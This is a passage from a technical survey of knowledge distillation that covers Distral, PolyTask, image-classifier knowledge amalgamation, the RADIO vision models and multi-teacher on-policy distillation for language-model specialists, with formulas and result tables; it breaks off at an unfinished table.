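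The average of ln(π_i / π_0) over the specialist's actions is the KL divergence from the specialist to the shared policy, so the second term penalizes the specialist for moving away from the shared policy. The average of −ln π_i is the entropy of the specialist's policy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions, so the third term rewards the specialist for continuing to try different actions.

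The KL term trains both the shared policy and the specialists. When it trains the shared policy, the specialists are the teachers and their probabilities weight the term, so this is forward KL. As the previous section showed, the best student under forward KL is an arithmetic mean of its teachers, which Teh and colleagues call the centroid of the task policies.

The mean gives more weight to specialists that visit a state more often. Suppose one specialist passes through a junction 300 times and turns left 90% of the time, while another passes through it 100 times and turns left 10% of the time. Ignoring the discount γ, the best shared policy turns left (270 + 10) / 400 = 70% of the time, whereas an unweighted mean would give 50%.

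The shared policy then influences the specialists. If it is held fixed for a moment, the best policy for specialist i is proportional to

π_0^α × exp(β Q_i), with α = c_KL / (c_KL + c_Ent) and β = 1 / (c_KL + c_Ent).

Q_i is again the value of an action in task i, but with the later KL and entropy terms included. Suppose c_KL and c_Ent are both 0.25, so that α is 0.5 and β is 2, and the shared policy turns left 80% of the time. If the two directions are equally valuable to the specialist, it will turn left 67% of the time. If turning right is worth 1 more, it will turn right 79% of the time. The shared policy therefore acts as a default that a specialist can override when its own rewards favor a different action.

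The shared policy is useful early in training, when a specialist may not have found any reward yet. The specialist tends to do what has worked in the other tasks rather than act at random, and what it learns then feeds back into the shared policy. In policy distillation and Actor-Mimic, the teachers stay fixed, so they do not learn from one another.

### How an easy task can capture every policy

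Without the entropy term, α is 1. Suppose one task is easy and its specialist solves it first, with a policy that nearly always takes the same action in a given state. The shared policy moves towards this specialist. In the harder tasks, the agents have not yet found any reward, so their Q-values do not favour any action, and the formula reduces to π_i = π_0. Every specialist now follows the easy task's policy. Because this policy rarely tries anything else, the agents may never reach the rewards that would teach them to behave differently.

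The entropy term keeps the specialists' actions more varied than the shared policy's. If the shared policy gives an action a probability of 1% and the only alternative 99%, a specialist that receives no reward will take the unlikely action 9% of the time when α is 0.5 and 1% of the time when α is 1.

### One column or two

In the simpler version of Distral, every policy has its own network, and the shared policy affects the specialists only through the KL penalty. Teh and colleagues also tried a two-column version, where a specialist's score for each action is

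α h(a, s) + β f_i(a, s).

Here h comes from the shared network and f_i from an adjustment for task i, which plays a smaller role but doesn't have fewer parameters. A softmax turns the total into probabilities. This form follows from the formula for the best specialist, whose logarithm is also a shared part plus a task-specific part. The shared network learns directly from the rewards in all the tasks as well as from the KL term. When it learns something, every specialist's behaviour changes immediately. Teh and colleagues warn that such fast transfer could stop the agents from exploring their own tasks properly.

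### What Distral achieved

The first test was a simple grid with two rooms joined by a corridor, where each task had its goal in a different place. Distral learned faster than agents that trained separately. Its shared policy learned to keep the agent moving through the corridor in whichever direction it was already going, which helps it reach any goal in the other room. This test used the KL term without the entropy term.

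Teh and colleagues then used three sets of tasks in a first-person 3D environment. Their baselines all used A3C, a standard reinforcement learning method of the time. One baseline trained a separate agent for each task, another trained a single agent on all the tasks, and a third used the two-column design without the KL penalty. The researchers ran every method 36 times, four times for each of nine combinations of settings.

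On eight mazes with fixed layouts, all versions of Distral learned faster than the three baselines and finished with higher scores. The two-column versions learned fastest. Versions without the entropy term learned faster than those with it but finished with lower scores, which fits the argument about exploration. The single A3C agent learned well in some runs and badly in others, while Distral depended much less on the choice of settings. The results were similar on four navigation tasks with layouts that changed from game to game.

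The last set consisted of eight laser-tag tasks, which differed more from one another. Only some required the agent to jump, and only some had fixed maps. Distral was not significantly better than separate training, the best baseline, but it clearly beat the single A3C agent. The one-column versions now did better than the two-column ones, probably because separate networks could learn features specific to their tasks.

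Most of these scores belong to the specialists, which remain separate policies at the end of training. Only π_0 combines the tasks, and Teh and colleagues tested it on its own in the mazes and navigation tasks but not in laser-tag. The two-column versions produced the best shared policies, and these were better when trained without the entropy term, although that term had improved the specialists' final scores in the mazes. Teh and colleagues attribute this to entropy letting the specialists move further from the shared policy. The best settings for the specialists are therefore not necessarily the best for a single combined model.

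### Finished specialists or linked ones

Policy distillation and Actor-Mimic start from trained specialists, so different teams can train the specialists at different times and by different methods. Combining them does not require the original rewards. But the specialists may already have learned different ways of doing the same thing, and the student has to handle those differences.

Distral discourages such differences from the start, but it requires all the tasks to train at the same time, and the KL penalty can hinder a specialist whose task requires unusual behaviour. The penalty applies to any difference in action probabilities, including differences that don't affect the score. In principle, it should therefore keep the specialists' dispositions closer together as well as their skills, but these experiments measured only performance.

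Le and Ta (2023), in *Distill Knowledge in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularization*, retested Distral on small grids. When two tasks shared a long zigzag corridor, Distral raised the average return from 1.5 to 4.4, out of a possible 6.4. In a maze whose three goals required conflicting behaviour, it raised the return only from −0.7 to 0.1, out of a possible 7.3, a gain that was small compared with the variation between the six runs. Distral was also most useful for similar tasks in Teh and colleagues' results.

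*PolyTask* (Haldar and Pinto, 2023) compared both designs on simulated robots. It first trains a separate expert for each task, using a few demonstrations and then reinforcement learning. It keeps the situations each expert met during training but replaces the recorded actions, many of which were unskilled early attempts, with the ones the finished expert would take. A single network then learns to reproduce those actions. The table gives the number of tasks each method effectively solved, calculated as the sum of its success rates, or of its scaled rewards for the running robot.

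| Method | Running robot (10 tasks) | Object manipulation (16 tasks) | Kitchen (6 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate experts | 7.31 | 15.6 | 4.8 |
| PolyTask | 7.12 | 14.6 | 4.5 |
| Joint training | 7.81 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Joint training with demonstrations | 8.79 | 12.0 | 2.6 |
| Distral | 0.08 | 0.9 | not tested |

PolyTask kept more than 90% of the experts' performance in all three sets. Joint training did better on the running robot, whose tasks differed only in torso length, and worse on the more varied tasks. This again suggests that the advantage of separate specialists depends on how different their tasks are.

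Distral's scores are harder to interpret. On object manipulation, ordinary joint training also failed without demonstrations, so their absence may explain much of Distral's result. It can't explain the result on the running robot, where joint training did well without demonstrations. Teh and colleagues had tested Distral with a small set of discrete actions, while these robots need continuous movements, so the method may have transferred badly.

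PolyTask's network also receives a description of the task, usually an image of the goal. When Haldar and Pinto gave it a simple task label instead, it solved 15.9 of the 16 manipulation tasks, up from 14.6. Some of the combined model's shortfall therefore came from uncertainty about which task it faced, not from a lack of capacity for all the skills. On a real robot arm, the combined policy effectively solved 5.2 of 6 tasks and the separate experts 5, but with only ten attempts per task, this difference is too small to show that either is better.

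### Adding one skill at a time

When a developer adds a new specialist to a model that already combines several, distilling on the new task alone would probably make the model forget the earlier tasks. PolyTask avoids this by storing the data from every task and distilling all the specialists again, which requires more storage as tasks accumulate.

Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, found a way to do without the old data. Their system has a "knowledge base", which stores the combined skills, and an "active column", which learns the current task and can use features from the knowledge base. Once the active column has learned the task, the researchers distil it into the knowledge base by minimising

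KL(π_k ‖ π_KB) + ½ γ Σ_j F_j (θ_j − θ_j,old)².

The first term is the forward KL from the active column's policy to the knowledge base's. The second is a penalty for changing each weight θ_j from its old value. F_j is the Fisher information from the earlier tasks, which also appeared in the formula for Fisher merging. It scales the penalty so that the weights that matter most to old skills change least. The constant γ is below 1 here, which lets the knowledge base gradually forget very old tasks.

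When six Atari games were learned in sequence, the active column scored 25% to 29% higher on a new game than a network that had learned only that game. Applying the weight penalty to a single network, with no separate active column, protected old skills but made new ones hard to learn. These networks reached only 49% to 57% of the score of a network trained on one game.

The system was less impressive at retaining what it had learned. Schwarz and colleagues also trained it to recognise characters from 50 alphabets, one after another. After one pass, its average accuracy was 70.3%, compared with 26.2% for ordinary sequential training and 88.3% for 50 separate networks. A single network with the weight penalty reached 70.0%, so almost all the protection against forgetting came from the penalty, not the distillation step. After five passes, the full system reached 82.8% and the single network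 with the penalty reached 79.2%.

It is also unclear whether distilling repeatedly is better than distilling once at the end. In *Progressive Reinforcement Learning with Distillation for Multi-Skilled Motion Control*, Berseth, Xie and colleagues (2018) taught a simulated two-legged walker to cross five kinds of terrain. The average reward was 0.698 when they distilled after each new terrain, 0.723 when they distilled once at the end, and 0.688 with joint training. However, repeated distillation preserved the original skills slightly better. Averaged over the five terrains, its final policy earned 3.4% more than the policies that had first learned each terrain, while the policy from the single distillation earned 2.4% less.

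Ignoring rewards had helped distillation in the Atari experiments, but Berseth and colleagues also point out a drawback. The loss treats every task as equally important, so a student may use much of its capacity to copy a teacher whose task matters little.

### Tests from 2026

In *Distillation for Efficient Multitask Manipulation Policies via Conditional Flow Matching*, Deshmukh, Mahdi and colleagues (2026) trained eight experts, each on one task with a simulated robot arm, such as opening a fridge or putting books on a shelf. The combined policy had the same architecture as a single expert. It received no task label, because the researchers assumed the tasks looked different enough for the policy to tell them apart.

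These policies plan a movement by gradually changing random numbers into a series of actions, with the network predicting the direction of each change. The student learned to match the relevant expert's predictions, and half of its training loss came from the original demonstrations. It succeeded in 79.5% of attempts, compared with 64.4% for the experts and 61.4% for a network trained jointly on the demonstrations alone. Another method of combining the experts, which matches their internal features, reached 73.5%.

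The gains were largest on tasks where the specialists were weak. Success at opening the fridge rose from 46% to 77%, and at taking a picture frame off a hanger from 35% to 77%. But success at opening a box fell from 99% to 83%, so the average can rise even when one specialist's best skill gets substantially worse.

Language models can also play games by reading and writing text. In *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained four specialists from an 8-billion-parameter model, two for the puzzle games sudoku and Mastermind and two for customer service. They tried three ways of combining the specialists into one student: training it on their recorded answers, using on-policy distillation, and doing both in that order.

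| Success rate (%) | Sudoku | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Separate specialists | 92.8 | 77.3 |
| Recorded answers | 93.8 | 76.5 |
| On-policy | 93.9 | 78.0 |
| Both in sequence | 94.8 | 78.6 |

All three methods recovered between 99% and 102% of the specialists' gains in the two games. Combining the games was too easy to show much about which method is best. The differences were larger in customer service for a telephone company, where a 30-billion-parameter student solved 88.0% of cases after training on recorded answers, 88.8% after on-policy distillation and 92.2% after both, compared with 92.8% for the specialist.

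## Experiments that combine image classifiers

In policy distillation, the student was always told which game it was playing, but a student that combines image classifiers is usually not told which teacher's classes an image belongs to. If one teacher recognises dog breeds and another recognises car models, the student has to choose among all the breeds and models for every image.

Shen, Wang and colleagues named this problem knowledge amalgamation in *Amalgamating Knowledge towards Comprehensive Classification* (2018). Each teacher recognises a different set of classes, and the student has to recognise all the classes. The student trains on unlabelled images, so it learns only from the teachers' outputs. This is useful because developers often publish a trained network but not the labelled data used to train it. Later work extended the idea to teachers that do different kinds of task.

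Distilling several teachers of the same task is easier than knowledge amalgamation, because the teachers all predict the same classes. Hinton and colleagues could average the predictions of their ten speech models. *Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation via Teacher-Informed Mixture Priors* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight on each input to the teachers that are more certain. It also trains the student on labelled examples, which can correct a teacher's mistakes. In knowledge amalgamation, the predictions can't be averaged because the dog teacher gives no probability for "pickup", and there are no labels to show which teacher is right.

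### Why the teachers' confidence is not comparable

Suppose the dog teacher knows only beagles and poodles, the car teacher knows only sedans and pickups, and both receive a photograph of a sedan. With invented scores, the result might be:

| Teacher | Class | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Beagle | 2.0 | 82% |
| Dog | Poodle | 0.5 | 18% |
| Car | Sedan | 1.0 | 69% |
| Car | Pickup | 0.2 | 31% |

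The dog teacher can't output "neither" because its probabilities must add up to 100% over the two breeds. Its training included no cars, so nothing in that training prevented it from giving a car a high beagle score. The car teacher classifies the sedan correctly, but the label with the highest score or probability across the two teachers is "beagle".

The level of the scores is also arbitrary. Adding 5 to both of the dog teacher's scores leaves its probabilities unchanged, so training on dogs barely constrains the level. But the same change would cause nearly every car to be classified as a dog when the two sets of scores are compared directly.

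Luo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Amalgamation from Heterogeneous Networks by Common Feature Learning*, split 120 dog breeds between two teachers, which were 45.1% and 50.7% accurate on their own halves. Choosing the breed with the highest score from either teacher gave 37.9% accuracy on all 120. Some drop is natural with twice as many options, but a single network trained with labels on all the breeds reached 53.0%, so the number of breeds can't explain the whole drop.

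### Combining features layer by layer

The simplest target for the student is the teachers' scores side by side, or (2.0, 0.5, 1.0, 0.2) in the example. Shen and colleagues used this target in 2018, after first fitting the student's earlier layers to the teachers' features. A layer of an image network produces many channels, each a grid of numbers that shows where some pattern occurs in the picture.

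Unlabelled images were first run through both teachers, which had the same architecture, and the two teachers' channels were stacked at each layer. A student that kept every channel would have twice as many inputs and outputs per layer as one teacher, and therefore about four times as many weights.

They then compressed the stack. At each position in the picture, a new channel is a weighted sum of the old ones:

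F_new,c = Σ_j w_c,j F_j.

A second set of weights reconstructs the original channels from the new ones, and training reduces the squared reconstruction error. If both teachers detect vertical edges, for example, the compressed features need to store that information only once. The student has more channels than one teacher but fewer than the two combined.

The researchers then fitted each layer's weights to turn the previous layer's compressed features into that layer's own. The network sets negative values to zero between layers, which can erase useful information, so they added a small adjustable step that mixes the channels before this happens. Without this step, accuracy on dogs fell from 45.3% to 25.3%. Small errors still build up from layer to layer, so they finished by training all the layers together to match the teachers' side-by-side scores.

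The tests used 120 dog breeds, 200 bird species, 100 aircraft variants and 196 car models. Each dataset had two teachers, one for each half of its classes. The table gives accuracy on all the classes in each dataset.

| Method | Dogs | Birds | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score from either teacher | 43.5 | 41.4 | 47.1 | 37.8 |
| Student trained on scores alone | 10.4 | 30.0 | 39.9 | 17.0 |
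| Layers fitted one at a time | 38.4 | 31.8 | 39.8 | 33.6 |
| Full method | 45.3 | 42.6 | 49.4 | 40.6 |

The student had about 70 million parameters, compared with 114 million for the two teachers together. Surprisingly, it also beat them by 1.2 to 2.8 points. A student that copied the scores perfectly would make the same mistakes as the teachers in the first row, so the improvement must come from imperfections in the copy. Perhaps the student smooths out some of the teachers' noise, as Rusu and colleagues suggested for games.

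When the student had to choose only among the classes of one half, it beat that half's teacher in seven cases out of eight, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. The exception was one half of the bird classes, where it scored 53.2% to the teacher's 53.8%. On dogs, the student got about 60% right within either half but only 45.3% when it chose among all the breeds. The student had kept the teachers' knowledge of their own classes, and most of the difficulty was in choosing among classes from both halves.

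### Teachers with different architectures

Fitting layer by layer requires teachers whose layers correspond. Luo and colleagues avoided this requirement by comparing only the networks' final features. Each network, including the student, has its own small layer that converts its features to 256 channels. The same channel might still respond to different things in different networks, such as fur in one and wheels in another. A small network shared by the teachers and the student therefore maps all the converted features into a common space of 128 channels.

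Training brings the student's features close to each teacher's in that space. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy,

‖ mean of φ(f_T) − mean of φ(f_S) ‖²,

where f_T and f_S are the teacher's and student's features and φ is a function that expands them, so that the comparison covers more than their simple averages. The networks could make this small by throwing away most of the information, so a second term requires that the teacher's original features can be rebuilt from the common ones. A third term matches the teachers' side-by-side scores, as before.

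The student scored 53.8% on the dog breeds, higher than both teachers and slightly higher than the network trained with labels. On Caltech 101, a set of everyday objects, it scored 73.7%, between the teachers' 71.7% and 75.4%. Plain distillation on scores came much closer to the full method here than in the 2018 experiments. In one comparison on dogs with a more modern student network, plain distillation scored 80.2% and the full method 81.3%.

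Luo and colleagues also combined teachers from different datasets, which is closer to the example of dogs and cars:

| Accuracy (%) | Dogs | Birds | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teachers | 87.1 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 82.9 |
| Student of two teachers | 84.3 | 78.9 | – | – |
| Student of three teachers | 83.1 | 77.7 | 79.0 | – |
| Student of four teachers | 82.5 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

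The last student was more accurate than three of its four teachers, but it had 50 layers and those three had only 18 or 34. The dog teacher was the only one with the student's architecture, and the student scored 4.6 points below it on dogs. Accuracy on the earlier subjects also fell each time another teacher was added. In the 2018 experiments, accuracy on one quarter of the dog breeds rose from 68.7% to 70.3% as the number of teachers grew from two to four, but all of those teachers specialised in dogs. A student may benefit from more teachers when their subjects are related, but have to divide its capacity between subjects when they are not.

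The unlabelled images can differ from the ones the teachers trained on. With two face-recognition teachers, a student trained on a different collection of faces did equally well on one test (98.1%) and slightly worse on another (86.4% instead of 87.7%).

### Choosing one teacher for each image

Sometimes several teachers are trained for the same task, and the student could learn from whichever is best on each image. In *Customizing Student Networks From Heterogeneous Teachers via Adaptive Knowledge Amalgamation*, Shen, Xue and colleagues (2019) choose the most confident teacher for each image, meaning the one whose probabilities have the lowest entropy. They first combine the teachers for each task into one network, and then combine those networks into the final student.

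The researchers tested this on photographs of celebrities. Three teachers that could tell whether a person was smiling were right 87.5% to 88.6% of the time, and the final student, which recognised four facial features, was right 90.8% of the time. Choosing a teacher for each image raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points on the three features tested. Working in two stages mattered more. Accuracy on blond hair was 95.1% with two stages and 86.1% when the researchers combined all the teachers at once.

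Entropy is a reasonable guide when the teachers share a task, but it can fail when they don't. In the sedan example, the dog teacher's entropy is 0.48 nats and the car teacher's is 0.62, so the rule would choose the dog teacher. Low entropy shows only that a teacher strongly prefers one of its own classes, and the picture may belong to none of them.

*UNIC* (2024) uses nearly the opposite rule. For each image, the student always learns from the teacher it currently matches worst, and training may randomly drop any of the others. This keeps the student from neglecting a difficult teacher, but it does not check which teacher is right.

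### General-purpose vision models

More recent work combines teachers that have no fixed list of classes. In *AM-RADIO*, Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2023) distilled three such models into one: CLIP, which matches pictures with text; DINOv2, which produces detailed features for each part of a picture; and SAM, which outlines objects. These teachers were trained separately on different objectives, unlike language-model specialists, which usually share a starting checkpoint.

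The student learns to reproduce the teachers' features on unlabelled images. It has one shared network and, for each teacher, a small adaptor network that converts the shared features into that teacher's format. A user who wants CLIP's abilities takes the output of the CLIP adaptor. This method avoids having to compare confidence scores from different teachers, which may not be comparable, but only because the user has already decided which teacher is relevant.

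NVIDIA has kept updating its AM-RADIO line with newer teachers. In *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) used SigLIP2 (an image-text model like CLIP), DINOv3 and SAM3. The table compares each student with its best teacher on each test. The tests in the last row differ between the two years.

| Test | 2023 teacher | AM-RADIO | 2026 teacher | C-RADIOv4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
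| Classifying by similar images | 85.3 | 86.1 | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| Labelling each part of a scene | 48.7 | 51.3 | 55.9 | 55.2 |
| Classifying by text descriptions | 83.9 | 82.9 | 84.8 | 83.1 |
| Replacing SAM's image network | 77.2 | 76.2 | 54.1 | 44.7 |

The students did well in the first two rows, where the test uses their features directly or trains a simple new classifier on them. They fell short there only against a DINOv3 model with more than ten times as many parameters. They trailed in the last two rows, where their output has to fit a component built for the teacher, such as its text network. A student can evidently be useful without being an exact replacement for its teacher. C-RADIOv4 came within 1.4 points of SAM3 on one set of natural images but fell 19 points short on sports equipment.

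AM-RADIO also unexpectedly learned to use image size as a cue for which teacher to imitate, because CLIP and DINOv2 had supervised it on small images and SAM on large ones. *RADIOv2.5* (2025) reports that AM-RADIO's score for labelling scenes fell from 51.3 to 33.0 when the image width doubled from 512 to 1,024 pixels. The new version learned from every teacher at both sizes, and its score rose from 51.6 to 53.9 with the same increase in width. A student may therefore seem to combine its teachers when it is actually switching between them based on an incidental feature of the input.

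### Teachers whose features differ in scale

Even with separate adaptors, one teacher can dominate the training of the shared network. In *PHI-S*, Ranzinger, Barker and colleagues (2024) found that the standard deviation of SAM's features was 191 times that of the version of CLIP they used. Squared error grows with the square of the scale, so a mistake of the same relative size added about 36,000 times as much to the loss for SAM as for CLIP. Of the ten training methods they compared, plain squared error gave the best results on SAM's own task and the worst on classification and scene labelling.

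The obvious remedy is to rescale the targets. Dividing each channel by its own standard deviation gives all channels the same variance, but it amplifies those that hardly vary. PHI-S first rotates the features so that all channels have the same variance, then divides them all by one number. If two uncorrelated channels have variances of 9 and 1, a rotation by 45 degrees gives each a variance of 5, and dividing by √5 brings both variances to 1. PHI-S had the best average rank of the ten methods, at 2.9, compared with 7.8 for plain squared error. Dividing all of a teacher's features by one number without the rotation came second at 3.8, so most of the benefit probably comes from putting the teachers on the same scale.

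One teacher can still dominate when only the directions of the features are compared. *C-RADIOv4* found that DINOv3's summaries of whole images pointed in much more varied directions than SigLIP2's. The mean squared angle from the average direction was 2.19 for DINOv3 and 0.69 for SigLIP2. DINOv3 would therefore have dominated, so *C-RADIOv4* divided the squared error in angle for each teacher by that teacher's spread. *Med-RADIO* (2026), which combines medical imaging models, makes the same correction to prevent one teacher from dominating the others, which it calls "teacher collapse". Language-model teachers can need a similar rescaling of their feedback.

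Putting teachers on one scale doesn't remove the conflict between them. *ViTok* (Xu and Sarkar, 2026) distilled SigLIP2 and DINOv3 into one student. Reducing DINOv3's weight from 1 to 0.1 raised classification accuracy from 84.8% to 85.7% but lowered the score for labelling scenes from 47.6 to 42.0. In the paper's best classifier, adding PHI-S raised the scene score from 46.5 to 48.5, equal to the DINOv3 teacher's, but lowered classification accuracy by 0.6 points.

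The student can also copy its teachers' defects. The C-RADIOv4 report describes patterns of noise in the teachers' features that appear at the same positions whatever the picture shows. Earlier students learned these patterns too. The researchers now shift the image by a different random amount for each network, so the student can't predict where the noise will fall. This encourages it to learn what depends on the picture.

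### Adding more teachers

The evidence on whether adding teachers helps is mixed. According to *RADIOv2.5*, including SAM raised the scene score from 50.3 to 51.1 in the first stage of training, once the researchers had balanced the teachers' scales. Using a small student, Xu and Sarkar found that adding SAM3 lowered classification accuracy from 84.5% to 79.4%, and that also adding hand-designed image features lowered it further, to 69.9%.

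In *GRAFT*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add one teacher at a time. A frozen copy of the previous student stands in for all the earlier teachers, so the new student learns from only two models at each step. They began with a student of DINOv2 that scored 45.5 at labelling scenes. Distilling SigLIP2 into it directly gave 82.6% classification accuracy but cut the scene score to 35.4. Their method gave 81.2% accuracy with a scene score of 46.0. In a sequence of four teachers, the student retained other skills less well. Its error in reconstructing human bodies rose from 70.8 to 78.1 over the two later additions, compared with 36.9 for the original, larger teacher.

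## On-policy distillation from several language-model specialists

Language-model specialists trained from the same checkpoint share a vocabulary, so each can give a probability to any token the student writes, whatever the subject. The student needs no separate output layer or adaptor for each teacher, which makes these specialists easier to combine than image classifiers in this respect. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) relies on this shared vocabulary. Ma and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Xiaomi, published a detailed account in June 2026.

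The developer first fine-tunes a base model on example answers from many domains, which produces the shared checkpoint. Each domain then gets its own copy of that checkpoint, and reinforcement learning turns the copy into a specialist. Finally, the developer freezes the specialists and returns to the shared checkpoint, which becomes the student. Each update of the student has five steps:

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts from all the domains.
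2. The student writes an answer to each prompt.
3. The program sends each answer to the specialist for that prompt's domain.
4. The specialist computes its own probability for every token in the answer, given the text before it.
5. The program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the specialist's.

At this stage, the specialists only score the student's answers and write none of their own. Ma and colleagues run each specialist as a separate service that scores some answers while the student is still writing others, and they report almost no extra waiting time. The domain labels are used only during training, so the finished student receives only a prompt.

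### The signal for each token

Let q be the student's probabilities and p_d those of the specialist for domain d. The loss is

L = E[ (1/|y|) Σ_t Σ_v q(v) ln( q(v) / p_d(v) ) ],

where y is the student's answer, |y| its length, t a position in it and v a token in the vocabulary. E is an average over prompts and over the student's answers. The inner sum is the reverse KL at one position. Dividing by the length stops long answers from counting for more than short ones.

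There is a cheaper way to minimise this that uses only the token the student actually wrote. For a fixed text so far, the gradient of the inner sum is

Σ_v q(v) [ ln( q(v) / p_d(v) ) + 1 ] ∇ ln q(v).

The "+ 1" contributes nothing, because the student's probabilities always add up to 1. What remains is an average over tokens drawn from the student, so one drawn token y_t gives an unbiased estimate of it. Training can therefore treat

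A_t = ln p_d(y_t) − ln q(y_t)

as a reward for that token and minimise −A_t ln q(y_t), with A_t as a constant. This is the policy-gradient form, and it fits into existing reinforcement learning software with a change to one calculation.

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the specialist gives it 0.5, the signal is ln 2.5, or about +0.92, and the update makes the token more likely. If the specialist instead gives it 0.02, the signal is ln 0.1, or about −2.30, and the update makes the token less likely. Ma and colleagues cap the signal at 5 in either direction, which it reaches when one model's probability is about 150 times the other's.

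The signal only measures whether the specialist would have been more or less likely to write that token. The loss does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

### One token, a few, or the whole vocabulary

Using a single token makes the signal noisy. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 while the teacher gives each 0.5. The reverse KL is 0.19. The signal is +0.92 a fifth of the time and −0.47 the rest of the time. It averages −0.19, but neither value is close to that. *KL for a KL* (2026) attributes unstable training to this variance, and *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) criticizes making the whole update at a position depend on one token.

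Scoring the full vocabulary removes this source of noise, although the text itself is still a random draw. It also requires substantial computing resources. The vocabulary of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, has about 150,000 tokens, so a 10,000-token answer involves 1.5 billion probabilities from each model. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) uses full-vocabulary scoring despite these demands because exact scoring is expected to behave better on text that a specialist would rarely write. *Motif 3* (2026) scores only the single token, even though software for full-vocabulary scoring was available.

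Top-k scoring is a compromise that uses only the k most likely tokens, but dropping the others means the loss is no longer lowest when the student matches the teacher. The derivative of q ln(q/p) with respect to q is ln(q/p) + 1, which is zero at q = p/e, or about 0.37p. If the teacher gives its top 64 tokens 97% of the probability, the truncated loss is lowest when the student gives them only 36% and moves the rest to tokens with low teacher probability. Ma and colleagues add p − q to the loss for each of the 64 tokens. The derivative then becomes ln(q/p), which is zero when q = p.

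Other developers rescale both models' probabilities to sum to 1 over the chosen tokens. *Compatibility Matters* (2026) notes that any probability the student gives to other tokens then receives no direct signal. A third option is to pool the leftover probability into one extra "token". In *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026), removing this pool lowered performance, even though it contributed little to the total KL.

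The choice between single-token and top-k scoring often matters less in practice than in theory. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that single-token scoring did about as well as top-k scoring with k of 4, 16 or 64. Only k = 1 was clearly worse. It always scores the student's most probable token, and a small update can change which token that is.

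### MiniLLM and GKD

Two papers from June 2023 supplied most of the method, with one teacher. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, minimised reverse KL on text written by the student and derived the policy-gradient form. Their signal for a token also includes the mismatch at every later position:

R_t = Σ_{t′ ≥ t} ln( p(y_t′) / q(y_t′) ).

A token's score therefore depends partly on the tokens that follow it. This gives the correct gradient for whole answers, but the gradient is noisy and can reward bad output. Some small students drifted into repeating phrases that the teacher scored highly. Because the mismatch adds up over the rest of the answer, the sum also favours short answers, and students could end up writing nothing. To counter these problems, Gu and colleagues computed the current token's share of the gradient exactly, drew each training token from a mixture of 20% teacher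 and 80% student, and averaged the later terms over the remaining length.

Agarwal and colleagues' method, Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), lets a developer choose separately what fraction of the training text the student writes and how to measure mismatch. The measure can be forward KL, reverse KL or something in between. GKD ignores how a token affects later positions, so training is more stable and takes less compute.

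MOPD uses MiniLLM's reverse KL and policy gradient, ignores later positions as GKD does, and adds the routing. Gu et al. and Agarwal et al. wanted to compress a large teacher into a smaller student, but in MOPD the student is usually the same size as its teachers and is the checkpoint they came from.

### The Qwen3 experiment

Ma and colleagues tested MOPD on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. They trained specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. The mathematics tests were two sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each problem. Specialist training raised the average score from 50.0 to 59.2 in mathematics, from 63.4 to 87.0 in instruction following and from 35.8 to 51.2 in software engineering.

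The table gives the recovery rate in each domain, calculated from the published scores. Ma and colleagues call the average a normalised score and write it as a decimal, so their 0.937 is 93.7%.

| Recovery rate (%) | Mathematics | Instructions | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPD | 91.0 | 95.4 | 94.8 | 93.7 |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 89.3 | 90.8 | 84.4 | 88.2 |
| Merging, scaled task vectors | 72.5 | 100.3 | 84.4 | 85.7 |
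| Training on specialists' answers | 81.4 | 100.9 | 64.9 | 82.4 |
| Reinforcement learning in sequence | 56.7 | 97.9 | 77.9 | 77.5 |
| Merging, plain average | 40.4 | 33.3 | 24.7 | 32.8 |

MOPD had the highest average and the smallest spread between domains. The sequential run learned instruction following first, then mathematics, then software engineering, and its mathematics score fell during the last stage. Training on the specialists' answers worked perfectly for instruction following and worst for software engineering, where one task can take up to 50 rounds of actions and results. Exposure bias would produce this pattern, because a longer task gives the student more chances to diverge from what its teacher did. The two merges used the same specialists, and the choice of factors changed the score by 53 points.

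MOPD's lead over joint training is somewhat uncertain because most of it comes from eight tasks in the software test. Each model tried the test's 500 tasks once. MOPD solved 252 and joint training 244, a difference that accounts for 3.5 of the 5.5 points between their averages. Later comparisons also cast doubt on the size of the advantage of on-policy training. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found that which model wrote the text made only a limited difference.

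MOPD also reached the specialists' level quickly, after about 25,000 answers in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while joint training needed 150,000 to 180,000 per domain to get close. However, the specialists had trained on about as many answers as joint training used before MOPD began, so the saving applies only to a developer who already has them. Xiaomi had already used the method on its much larger MiMo-V2-Flash model.

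Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, obtained a similar result with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and specialists in mathematics and code. They also pushed the student past its teachers. On-policy distillation, they show, is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of ln(p/r) and an equally weighted penalty for moving away from r, where r is the probability under some reference model. With the shared checkpoint as the reference, the reward measures how far reinforcement learning moved the specialist. Multiplying this reward by a factor λ changes the best student to one whose probabilities are proportional to

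p^λ r^(1−λ).

For λ between 0 and 1, the target is a weighted geometric mean of the specialist's and the checkpoint's probabilities. When λ is above 1, the target moves further from the checkpoint than the specialist did. For example, if the checkpoint gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the specialist gives it 0.5, a λ of 1.25 sets the target at about 0.63 before rescaling.

| Average score | Mathematics | Code |
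|---|---|---|
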